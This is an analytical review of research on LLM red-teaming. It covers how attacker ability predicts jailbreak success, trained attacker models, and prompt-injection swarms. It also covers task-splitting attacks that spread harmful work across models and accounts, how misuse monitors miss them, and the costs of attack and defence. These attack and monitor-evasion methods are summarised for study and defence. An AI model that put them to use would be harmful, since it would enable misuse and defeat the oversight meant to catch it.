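Panfilov and colleagues ran their 22 unlocked attackers against 29 targets. Without the unlocking, refusals could have distorted the comparison. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most models trained to follow instructions refuse to write attack prompts, even when told that the purpose is red-teaming. Llama 3.3 70B failed as an attacker for this reason, while the attackers used in *ATTCK-R* included a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A comparison that ignored refusals might therefore rank a 0.6B model that complies above a 70B model that refuses.

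For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues used four published attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, and 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request.

General ability here means the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, an exam of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten possible answers. Attackers with higher scores succeeded on more requests. An attacker's success rate fell quickly once the target's score was higher than its own. The number of parameters matters only indirectly, since a recent small model can outscore an older and larger one.

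### The capability gap as a formula

Differences between exam scores are hard to compare directly. Going from 50% to 55% is a modest improvement, but going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of a model's mistakes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit of 0.5 is 0, because the odds are even. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the logit of 0.4 is about −0.41. The capability gap δ is the difference between the two models' logits, and the study relates it to the ASR with a straight line:

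δ = logit(attacker score) − logit(target score)

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The slope k sets how fast success changes with the gap, and b is the logit of the success rate when both models have the same score. The researchers fitted a line for each target, and the median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

With equal scores, δ is 0, so the logit of the success rate is b, or −0.79. The success rate is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.40 and the target 0.80, δ is about −1.79. Multiplying δ by 1.73 and adding b gives −3.89, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of about 2%.

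| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | +1.79 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −1.79 | 2% |

No level of ability is too low for an attack to succeed, but the odds of success fall steeply as the attacker gets weaker. Doubling the attacker's odds of a correct answer multiplies its odds of a successful attack by about 3.3. An attacker would need a score of about 0.86 to succeed on half the requests against a target that scores 0.80.

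The table also shows that a model in service becomes easier to attack as open-weight models improve. If the best attacker that people can easily run goes from 0.40 to 0.80, the predicted success rate against the same target rises from 2% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues list this among the main risks that follow from their results.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the slope, because the study's reported values of b are hard to reconcile. The median is given as −0.79, but most of the values in the table of fits for individual targets are positive, and a positive b means a success rate above 50% at equal scores. If b were +0.5, the predicted success rate would be 62% at equal scores and 7% for an attacker scoring 0.40 against a target scoring 0.80, which is still low but slightly higher than the prediction using the median.

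Low success rates are also hard to measure with 50 requests. An attacker with a true rate of 2% would break one request on average, and has about a 36% chance of breaking none. A measured rate of zero can't go into the fit without some adjustment, because the logit of zero is minus infinity.

### Some targets resist more than their scores predict

Early Llama models are the main exception. They have low scores by current standards, so the formula predicts that a good attacker should break them easily, but they were much harder to break than predicted. Meta tuned them heavily for safety, which probably mattered more than their general ability. PAIR's original results support this explanation, since the attack broke Vicuna 13B far more often than Llama 2 7B, which isn't a more capable model.

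The exception exposes a limit of the method. For a single target, the formula can be rearranged as:

logit(ASR) = k × logit(attacker score) + [b − k × logit(target score)]

Everything in the square brackets is constant for that target. By running many attackers against it, we can estimate the total in the brackets, but not how much comes from the target's ability and how much from its safety tuning. Evidence that ability protects a target therefore has to come from comparing different targets, which differ in many other ways. For instance, more capable models are usually newer, so their developers have had longer to learn from published attacks.

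*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication, and its results support only the half of the pattern that concerns attackers. The Google DeepMind study tested prompt injection in 100 invented scenarios. In each, an AI agent uses software tools to do something for a user, and the attacker controls part of the text that one tool returns. The attack succeeds if the agent then uses an unrelated tool in exactly the way the attacker wanted. In one example, an agent that has just booked a tutoring session records somebody's vital signs.

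The attacker in these tests is a swarm of agents organised in teams. They try out injections, look at the best ones other agents have found and leave notes for each other. Every target resisted less when a more capable model ran the swarm. This agrees with Panfilov and colleagues, although ability may matter more in a swarm than in a simple search, because the agents also have to coordinate.

The targets' general ability was a poor predictor of how well they resisted the injections. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash do well on general benchmarks but resisted remarkably poorly. One possible reason is that Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals, so a target couldn't protect itself just by recognising that an action was dangerous. A capable model might be better at recognising danger, which would help it with the HarmBench requests but not with these injections. Another possible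 reason is that the developers of these models did less to train them against injection.

### What makes a model a good attacker?

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was more closely related to attackers' MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. They take this as a sign that persuasion matters, and recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The inference is reasonable but rests on only 22 attackers. Models that do well in one subject also usually do well in others, so it is hard to separate the subjects' effects, and MMLU-Pro's psychology questions don't require a model to persuade anyone.

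Other studies have found capable models that attack badly. Qwen3 235B, for example, broke few requests in the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, largely because it revealed its plans to the target. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer reversal. Eight attackers tried to make two Llama 3.1 models give answers that were unfaithful to the material in front of them. The most successful attacker was also the smallest:

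| Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10.3% | 13.0% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was the better attacker, as the capability gap would suggest. But the differences between families were bigger, and Phi-3.5-mini beat models almost 20 times its size. It also did slightly better against the larger target. All the rates are low, and the task differs from jailbreaking because the attacker doesn't have to overcome the target's safety tuning. But the result suggests that size alone is a poor reason to choose or dismiss an attacker.

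A small attacker might also get help from a more capable judge, as TAP's 13B attacker did from GPT-4. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by changing the judge. A better judge was better at picking the most effective prompt from those the attacker had written, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed. Apparently, more accurate scores during the search helped the attacker little. Someone who can make all 25 attempts could therefore use a small judge as well as a small attacker. A good judge would be more useful to someone who wants to send only one prompt to the real target.

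This result probably doesn't extend to training, in which the judge's verdicts change the attacker's weights. Padmakumar and colleagues found that attackers trained this way generally improved more when the target model itself judged the attempts than when an ordinary Qwen3-8B did.

### More attempts in place of ability

The predictions from the capability gap are for 25 attempts, and a weak attacker can often make many more. If every request were equally difficult and every attempt independent, the 2% success rate would imply about a 0.08% chance per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would break about 55% of the requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because requests differ in difficulty and attackers repeat themselves.

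Random variation, as in Best-of-N, avoids the repetition and requires no ability. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made around 10,000 such attempts per request against mid-sized open-weight models and succeeded on most of its 400 test requests. Evidently, a few lines of ordinary code can be enough for an attack if the target's owner allows enough attempts.

The number of attempts an attacker needs is difficult to predict. Earlier research had described success as rising with the number of attempts according to a fixed power law, which would let researchers extrapolate from a few attempts to many. *Escaping Alignment* found no fixed power law. The shape of the curve at high numbers of attempts depended on the hardest requests in the test set, so a different set would give a different forecast. Some requests had not succeeded even once by the last attempt.

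Attackers that revise their prompts, by contrast, get most of their successes early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful intents. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from methods in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after a refusal, and these jailbreaks usually took only one or two revisions. The 2023 PAIR paper reported the same pattern with much weaker models. More attempts may therefore help a random program, which never runs out of variations, more than they help a language model that has only a few effective approaches.

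### Will people become too weak to red-team?

Panfilov and colleagues also use their curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do. They treat a person as an attacker with a fixed score, so the predicted success rate falls as each generation of targets scores higher. If a skilled person would score 0.90 on MMLU-Pro, the formula with the median values predicts that they would break 31% of requests on a target that also scores 0.90, 11% on one that scores 0.95 and under 1% on one that scores 0.99.

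This is an extrapolation from language models to people, and there are several reasons to doubt the numbers. Skill at red-teaming may depend little on what an exam measures. Human red-teamers also learn from one target to the next, share what works and can use AI models. The formula is least reliable near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 changes the gap almost as much as raising it from 0.40 to 0.80, although it takes only 4 more correct answers per 100 questions, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of those.

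Evidence from prompt injection partly fits the forecast. Kurakin and colleagues describe human red-teaming in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, as close to saturation. Less than 1% of the attacks that people devised there work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, these attacks were reused from the competition, and they are easier to resist than people attacking the new models directly. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm still found working injections against models that had looked robust on this test. A model may therefore resist old human attacks partly because its developer already knew about them.

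*GPT-Red* compares OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers and with frontier models that were only instructed to attack, using held-out tasks from the same competition. The paper describes GPT-Red as the state of the art. If human red-teamers do fall behind, they may be replaced by models trained specifically to attack, not just by models with higher exam scores.

### Trained 8B attackers do not fit the curve

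Trained attackers succeed far more often than the formula predicts. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Transluce trained, answers a little under half of MMLU-Pro correctly, while leading models of 2025 scored around 85%. For scores of 0.48 and 0.85, the formula predicts a success rate of about 2% within 25 attempts. Transluce's attacker succeeded against GPT-5-main on 78% of its tasks with a single attempt. According to the formula, an attacker would need a score of about 0.95 to do that well, even with 25 attempts.

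Different tasks and judges explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not much. For a true success rate of 2% to be measured as 78%, the judge would have had to count more than three quarters of the attacker's failures as successes. The judges that Burzyński and colleagues compared on similar tasks disagreed far less often than that. Bullwinkel and colleagues, among others, also measured large gains when they tested the same small model before and after training, with the same target, requests and judge.

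Comparisons between studies need care, even when the judging is strict. The red-team study of Anthropic's models counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it. It recorded 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the newer Fable 5.1. The higher count could reflect a weaker target or a stronger or more persistent attacker, because the researchers used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 and only partly completed one of the attack campaigns against Fable 5.

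A better explanation for the success of trained attackers is that they have a skill MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. Training changes how a model writes attack prompts but presumably doesn't teach it any law or physics, so its MMLU-Pro score would stay about the same while its success rate rises. Some of this skill carries over to new targets, at least easier ones, as it did for the best attacker Bullwinkel and colleagues trained.

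The attackers have also learned about particular targets. During training, an attacker may send thousands of prompts to the target and receive a score for each, while the attackers in the study by Panfilov and colleagues had 25 attempts. When a trained attacker succeeds in a single attempt, that success depends on the earlier prompts, which the reported success rate doesn't count. This is explicit in *Red-TTT*, where the attacker keeps training during the attack and uses what it learns about the target in every later prompt.

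The failures of transfer support this second explanation. The attacker that Transluce trained only against gpt-oss-20b did about as badly against GPT-5-main as the formula predicts for an untrained model, but it usually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, another target far stronger than itself. Neither explanation is sufficient by itself, because what the attacker learned also worked on a target it had not been trained against, but the target's ability did not predict where it would work.

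Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not hold for specially trained attackers. It is best understood as describing general-purpose models that are told to attack and allowed a short search. A large capability gap seems to protect the target from these models. But the curve may greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker that can practise on the target or a close substitute.

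Outsiders have difficulty checking this. Kurakin and colleagues note that most groups release neither their code nor their attacker models, because of legitimate concerns about misuse, so nobody else can run those attackers on new targets. The only open-source attacker of this adaptive kind that the team could reproduce, Siren from Facebook Research, had very little success even against previous-generation models. A published attacker may soon become obsolete unless somebody retrains or adapts it.

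### Separating skill from practice on the target

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the same small models different preparation and then testing them all on the same targets, with the same judge and with requests that none of them had practised:

| Preparation of the attacker | What high success would suggest |
|---|---|
| No training, 25 attempts | General ability is enough |
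| No training, as many attempts as a training run uses | The number of attempts matters most |
| Training on other targets only | The attacker has learned a general skill |
| Training on the test target | With failure in the other rows, the attacker has learned that target's weaknesses |

The small models would need a range of MMLU-Pro scores, measured again after training. Researchers could then plot separate capability curves for trained and untrained attackers. The trained attackers' curve will be higher with the same slope if training gives every attacker the same advantage, or flatter if training makes general ability less important.

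Each attacker's refusals would also need to be measured separately. *ATTCK-R* measures them with a completion rate, the share of requests for which the attacker produces a usable prompt instead of refusing or giving up. The paper suggests varying the attacker and recording both this rate and the attack success rate, but leaves that work to others.

Existing studies have done parts of the full experiment. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same software and the same ten data-theft scenarios, with an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini as the target, and ran each attacker three times. Differences in software therefore can't explain a difference in results, but the two attackers may differ in more than their attack training. Burzyński and colleagues separated the requests their attackers had practised from unfamiliar ones, but trained the attackers on the target itself. Yin and colleagues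 varied the practice targets but used only one attacker, a 4B model.

The limited evidence suggests that training makes attack success depend less on the attacker's size. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, size made much less difference among trained attackers than among untrained ones. That comparison rests on only two pairs of models, all tested against GPT-4.1, and when success rates are already above 80%, a stronger attacker has less room to do better.

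## Can a weak model misuse a strong one that never misbehaves?

An attacker who cannot jailbreak a large model may still be able to misuse it by splitting a harmful task between it and a weak model that does not refuse, as Jones and colleagues did in 2024. The attacker gives the strong model only the difficult but harmless parts and uses the weak model for the harmful ones, so a jailbreak test would find nothing wrong with the strong model.

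Jones and colleagues describe the attack as a series of turns. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt, using everything the models have written so far. The attack succeeds if any output meets a criterion for harm, such as being a working malicious program. A second model helps only if its strengths differ from the first model's.

### Who divides the task

A person can choose one way to divide a whole class of tasks between the two models. The strong model produces a complete but harmless piece of work, and the weak model then makes it harmful. Jones and colleagues tested this method with deliberately flawed code and sexually explicit images.

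If a person can't see an obvious way to split up the harmful task, the weak model can do it. It writes three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, and the strong model solves them. The weak model then uses the solutions as worked examples when it attempts the original task. It has to judge which examples would help, but it doesn't need to solve them itself.

As a comparison, each model also worked alone, in one step and, where it could, with the same division of the task. The table gives each model's better result:

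| Task | Who divided it | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit images, everyday activities | Person | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Person | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | Person | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Weak model | 11% | 2% | 22% |

The image models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3, and the script models were Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus. All four are now obsolete. When DALL-E 3 worked alone, it had only one step, because it did not offer image editing at the time. The researchers themselves rated the images, without knowing which model had made each one. GPT-4 judged the scripts, and its judgments are weaker evidence than running the scripts would have been.

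Some of the gain can come from dividing the task, even without a second model. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, wrote 4% of the hacking scripts successfully in one step, 11% when it divided the task without help, and 13% with help from Opus. In a fourth experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower someone's opinion of a politician. Combining models raised the success rate by 5 percentage points when the tweets had to sway one person and by 33 when they had to sway two. GPT-4 simulated those people's reactions, so the experiment is weak evidence about real manipulation.

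### Would a search engine do as well?

An obvious objection is that the strong model may add little to what an attacker can already get elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and open-weight models without refusals were enough to solve most existing safety tests. A pair of models could do well on such a test even if the strong one contributed nothing. They therefore measure misuse uplift:

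uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − weak model's success rate alone

The researchers generated 4,800 questions and, to leave room for uplift, kept the 50 biology questions that small models usually got wrong, Claude refused, and less restricted strong models could answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and the best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Using Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model to divide the questions raised accuracy to 45.3%, and training it to divide them better raised accuracy to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice and the weak model scored near chance on its own, so the uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% suggests.

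The test also only partly answers the objection. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, and two of the three, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, have open weights. An attacker who could run or rent those models could have answered all 50 questions without GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore gives uplift to someone limited to a 7B model, but not to every attacker.

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the strong model's contribution, using newer models. They began with 43 exercises from CyBench, a collection of security competition problems, and 43 real software flaws from BountyBench. They kept only the tasks that the strong model solved when asked directly but refused when an instruction was added, and that a small unlocked model failed in three attempts. The small model then got up to three more attempts with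 the same software, and this time it could ask the strong model questions. Every question came with the added instruction, and the strong model had no record of earlier questions.

| Small model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 helping | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 helping | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 helping | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
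| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

A few of these successes may be due to luck, because the small model had extra attempts as well as help. But Muse Glimmer failed every BountyBench task, which suggests that extra attempts alone were seldom enough to succeed.

The small model has to be capable enough to use the strong model's help. On one BountyBench task, Gemma 4 31B inspected the files itself, asked three questions about specific obstacles and tested each answer. Muse Glimmer, which is almost the same size, kept asking the strong model to read files that only Muse Glimmer could open. This kind of attack seems to require a more capable attacker than prompt search does, because the attacker has to assemble the final result.

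The refusals in this experiment were partly artificial. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench exercises when asked directly, so someone who wanted those solutions could have asked for them. The results matter for tasks that a company actually withholds.

Russinovich and colleagues scored answers about eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack on a 100-point scale. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with software that helped it divide the task, and 83.1 when it could also question GPT-5.5. Most of the improvement came from the software, which also gave the model information about the scoring criteria. GPT-5.5's help raised scores most where the science has ordinary uses, and little or not at all where the purpose was obvious from the questions. A language model assigned the scores, and a better-written answer might not be more useful in a laboratory.

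An attacker can also train a weak model on a strong model's answers, so that the weak model keeps what it learns. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 39% of the gap between them on dangerous chemistry tasks. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped much less. This is some evidence that the strong model offers more than public information, although textbooks contain only part of what is public.

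The strong model probably helps an attacker most on tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. Open-weight models keep catching up, so any particular advantage is temporary, but each new closed model can do more tasks that open-weight models can't.

### Why refusals and filters miss it

Refusal training teaches a model to respond to what a request reveals. If an attacker divides a task well, the requests don't reveal its harmful purpose, which stays on the attacker's own computer. A filter that checks one answer at a time has the same problem, because an honest programmer or chemist might want the same answer. Blocking every answer that could contribute to harm would make the model much less useful.

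In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect with 253 harmful computer tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying records. Six of the seven AI agents they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the agents received the same tasks in pieces, with no memory of earlier pieces, they refused a piece in only 6% to 17% of tasks. They completed 43% to 68% of the tasks this way, up from at most 3%. Three safety classifiers labeled about 97% of the pieces harmless.

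An unlocked 8B model refused none of the tasks when given them whole, but it completed none of them, so unlocking it was not enough. However, GPT-4o divided the tasks into steps, and a small model might divide them less well. The agents carried out every step themselves, including the harmful ones, without recognising what they were doing. Jones and colleagues studied a stricter case, in which the strong model's work is harmless.

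Training a filter on this kind of attack helps somewhat. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 8B pairs of requests, one from a harmful task and one from a harmless task. Before training, it rated the harmful one as more suspicious 60% of the time for divided tasks and 71% for jailbreaks, where guessing would give 50%. Training on examples of the exact attack raised these rates to 76% and 89%, but divided tasks remained harder to detect.

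### Reading requests together

A monitor is more likely to detect a harmful goal when it reads several requests together. In the same 2025 study, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for each user's grouped requests. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can displace harmful requests from a recent history by asking many innocent questions. Such padding still caused many more false alarms.

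Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that read a conversation as it unfolds. When allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the divided tasks. A 10% false-alarm rate is high for a public service. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, a monitor that catches 95% of misuse at that rate would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones in every 100,000.

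The monitors also timed their alarms poorly. Even the best ones, which judged the agent's actions, raised their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 33% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation. Most monitor models also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. They seem to react partly to the subject of a conversation and not just to what the agent does. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the conversations, so the rates on real traffic could be quite different.

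An attacker can avoid both kinds of monitor by spreading the pieces over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, using the open-weight gpt-oss-120b to direct several GPT-5.2 agents. The attack solved 37% to 40% of a set of hard security exercises, while gpt-oss-120b working alone with simpler software solved none.

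Their defence groups requests from different accounts by similarity of meaning. If suspicion builds up within a group, a language model reads the requests together. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. The advantage is useful but modest, and harmful traffic is presumably a much smaller share of the total in real services than in either test.

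Grouping requests by meaning can fail if the pieces of a task look unrelated. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching for earlier requests that serve the same hidden goal, even if their wording and subject differ.

### When the company can't tell who is asking

Any monitor is limited if the company can't link an attacker's accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that requests from one attacker who combines the answers can look identical to the company to requests from several honest users who don't. No analysis of the requests can distinguish these cases.

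They calculate what this costs a defender who knows exactly which requests could contribute to a harmful task. If the attacker gets one try at each piece, then:

lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the number of honest requests the company is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one example, 91 harmful tasks need 365 different pieces, each of which one honest user also wants. To stop a task, the company must block at least one of its pieces, which also blocks an honest request. D is therefore 91, or about 25% of the honest requests. If the company will block only 1% of honest requests, B is 3.65 and attacks still succeed 96% of the time.

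The calculation covers only honest requests for the pieces that an attacker needs. If these make up 1% of traffic, blocking a quarter of them affects 0.25% of all requests. A company might accept that for the most dangerous subjects, although it would hinder people doing legitimate work in those fields. Attackers can also learn from repeated attempts. In one test, an attacker that learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

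Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including a version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts and a policy that was told exactly which piece each request would supply, information no real company would have. Any policy that stopped the attacks also blocked more than 1% of the matching honest requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. This is less favourable than Brown and colleagues' result, probably because many of the honest users here wanted the same things as the attacker, not just ordinary help with code and websites.

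An attacker is much easier to stop if the company can recognise honest users. When honest requests come from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, the company can restrict new accounts without inconveniencing many people. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend linking identities reliably or making new ones costly, and Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users before giving them access to some scientific capabilities. Such checks reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users. They also work only within one company, and an attacker can divide the questions among several companies, as Russinovich and colleagues note.

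## How much do attack and defence cost?

Making new accounts expensive raises an attacker's bill, but how much this matters depends on the rest of the bill and on what the defence costs the company. Each side has four kinds of cost:

| Cost | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One-off training | Training the attacker model, if it needs any | Safety tuning, training against known attacks, building filters |
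| Each attempt | Running the attacker and judge, and paying for the target's replies | Extra computation on every request, honest or harmful |
| Human labour | Designing the attack and checking whether the answer is right | Red-teaming, writing rules and reviewing alarms |
| Failure | Wasted queries, a closed account, perhaps exposure | A harmful answer that nobody can recall, or an honest user refused |

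An attacker can stop after one success on one request, while a defender has to guard against every harmful request anyone might send, without refusing honest users. But the defender can spread the cost over every request the model answers. If a defence costs $1 million to build and the model then answers a billion requests, the defence adds a tenth of a cent to each. A check that costs a tenth of a cent to run on each request adds the same amount again, and the company keeps paying for it as long as the model is in service.

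### What a trained attacker costs

Transluce reports that training its 8B attacker, which broke several leading models of 2025, took up to 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most 288 chip-hours. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so renting the chips would cost up to about $850. In mid-October, the cost would have been up to about $790 at the $2.74 hourly rate from an index of completed rentals, or $1,020 at the median advertised rate of $3.53, based on figures in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

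The target's replies cost more than the chips. Transluce put them at $1,000 to $2,000 for an ordinary closed model, and as much as $5,000 to $10,000 for a flagship:

| Target | Chips | Target queries | Total | Share spent on queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed model | $850 | $1,000–2,000 | $1,850–2,850 | 54–70% |
| Flagship closed model | $850 | $5,000–10,000 | $5,850–10,850 | 85–92% |

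These totals combine 2025 query prices with a 2026 chip price, and they leave out wages and abandoned experiments. A small criminal group or a determined individual could still afford them. Shrinking the attacker model further would save little, because most of the money goes to the company that owns the target model.

Training an attacker against open-weight models avoids that expense. Slingshot's training took about 156 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $460 at the H100 rate. Burzyński and colleagues report a cost of $50 to $200, also for open-weight targets.

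When the attacker is a large model, running it can be the largest cost of an attack. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, a prompt injection system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to search for attack strategies instead of training a small model. Model queries cost only about $20, but that excludes the use of Claude, which a subscription covered. Without the subscription, queries to the attacker model would have made up most of the cost. For comparison, the paper estimates that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may need 10,000 queries to the target, which would cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5, or at least a cent per query.

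The attacker's own computation can be much cheaper than that. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that, in runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, its method produced about 100 prompt injection attempts per minute on two graphics processors, while PIMiner produced about 2. If the processors rented at the H100 rate, each attempt would cost about a tenth of a cent for AutoPI and 5 cents for PIMiner, before any fee for the target's replies.

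Some training runs are still too expensive, though. In *AutoPI*, Yin and colleagues report that they lacked the budget to train their 4B attacker against the next, more robust model in their sequence.

### When is training worth the money?

If attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

On GPT-4.1, Transluce's trained attacker succeeded on 95% of single attempts, while Best-of-N, which needs no training, succeeded on 5%. If every attempt costs one cent, a success costs about 1 cent with the trained attacker and 20 cents with Best-of-N. Training would then save about 19 cents per success, so it would take nearly 10,000 successes to repay the lowest training bill in the table, $1,850. Someone who wants a single answer from a target like GPT-4.1 would waste money by training an attacker.

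Training makes more sense when repeated attempts almost never succeed. At a success rate of one in a million, the same one-cent attempts would cost $10,000 per success, about as much as training against a flagship model. Training also makes sense when the company is likely to notice 20 failed attempts, since losing the account may hurt the attacker more than paying for the queries.

Failed searches can cost more than successful ones. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) measured this for coding agents that look for security holes in software. A successful scan with GPT-5 cost $0.150 on average and a failed one $0.505. With GPT-5.5, the averages were $0.435 and $3.474. The GPT-5 figures imply that about a third of the scans failed and that the failed scans accounted for more than 60% of the total cost.

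Breaking into software is a different task from jailbreaking a model, but the same explanation probably applies to both. A search can stop once it succeeds, but may otherwise continue until the budget runs out. An attacker using a method like PAIR could waste less by giving up after a few attempts, because most of PAIR's successes come early.

### A tuned 30B model against frontier attackers

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA presented a direct comparison of cheap and expensive attackers. Forkast, a trade news site, listed the talk as "Cost-Effective, Private, Frontier-Grade". The results below come from an attendee's account of the talk.

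Their attacker, AgentBreaker, is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight NVIDIA model. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run. It looks for ways to misuse the tools that an AI agent has, such as access to files. Lanyado and Cohen tested it on 30 agents and counted the share of vulnerable tools that each attacker managed to exploit:

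| Attacker | Exploit success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% |
| AgentBreaker | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% |
| The same 30B model, untuned | 52.4% |

An average scan cost about $0.69 with a frontier model and $0.007 with the untuned small model. The talk advertised AgentBreaker as 75 to 125 times cheaper than frontier models, but those figures are for the untuned model. AgentBreaker costs about a cent per scan, 1.4 times as much as the untuned model, so it is roughly 54 to 89 times cheaper than frontier models.

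The success rates are less certain than the difference in price. A gap of two percentage points means little with only 30 agents. ThreatCluster's *Black Hat USA 2026 Reveals New AI Agent Exploitation Threats* (2026) also reports a 56% success rate for WASP-OS, a fine-tuned 30B NVIDIA model that appears to be an earlier version of the same system.

The saving would also be proportionally smaller for an attacker who has to pay for the target's replies, which the quoted prices don't seem to include. If those replies added 20 cents to each scan, the total would be 89 cents with a frontier attacker and 21 cents with AgentBreaker, making the small model only about four times cheaper.

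The training run took less than an hour on one server. If the server held eight chips, that would cost about $25 at the H100 rate or $75 at the rate for the newer B200. The price of a scan excludes the labour of developing the attacker, most of which seems to have gone into the training data. Lanyado and Cohen first asked a language model to expand a few successful attacks into a larger set, but the results were too similar to be useful. They then built thousands of simulated agents for the attacker to practise on. They also had to correct the judge, which had counted an attack as successful when it only made the agent print a greeting.

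Frontier models used as attackers also sometimes refused the task, which ended the scan. Using them would have meant sending details of a company's agents to an outside provider.

### When both sides spend more

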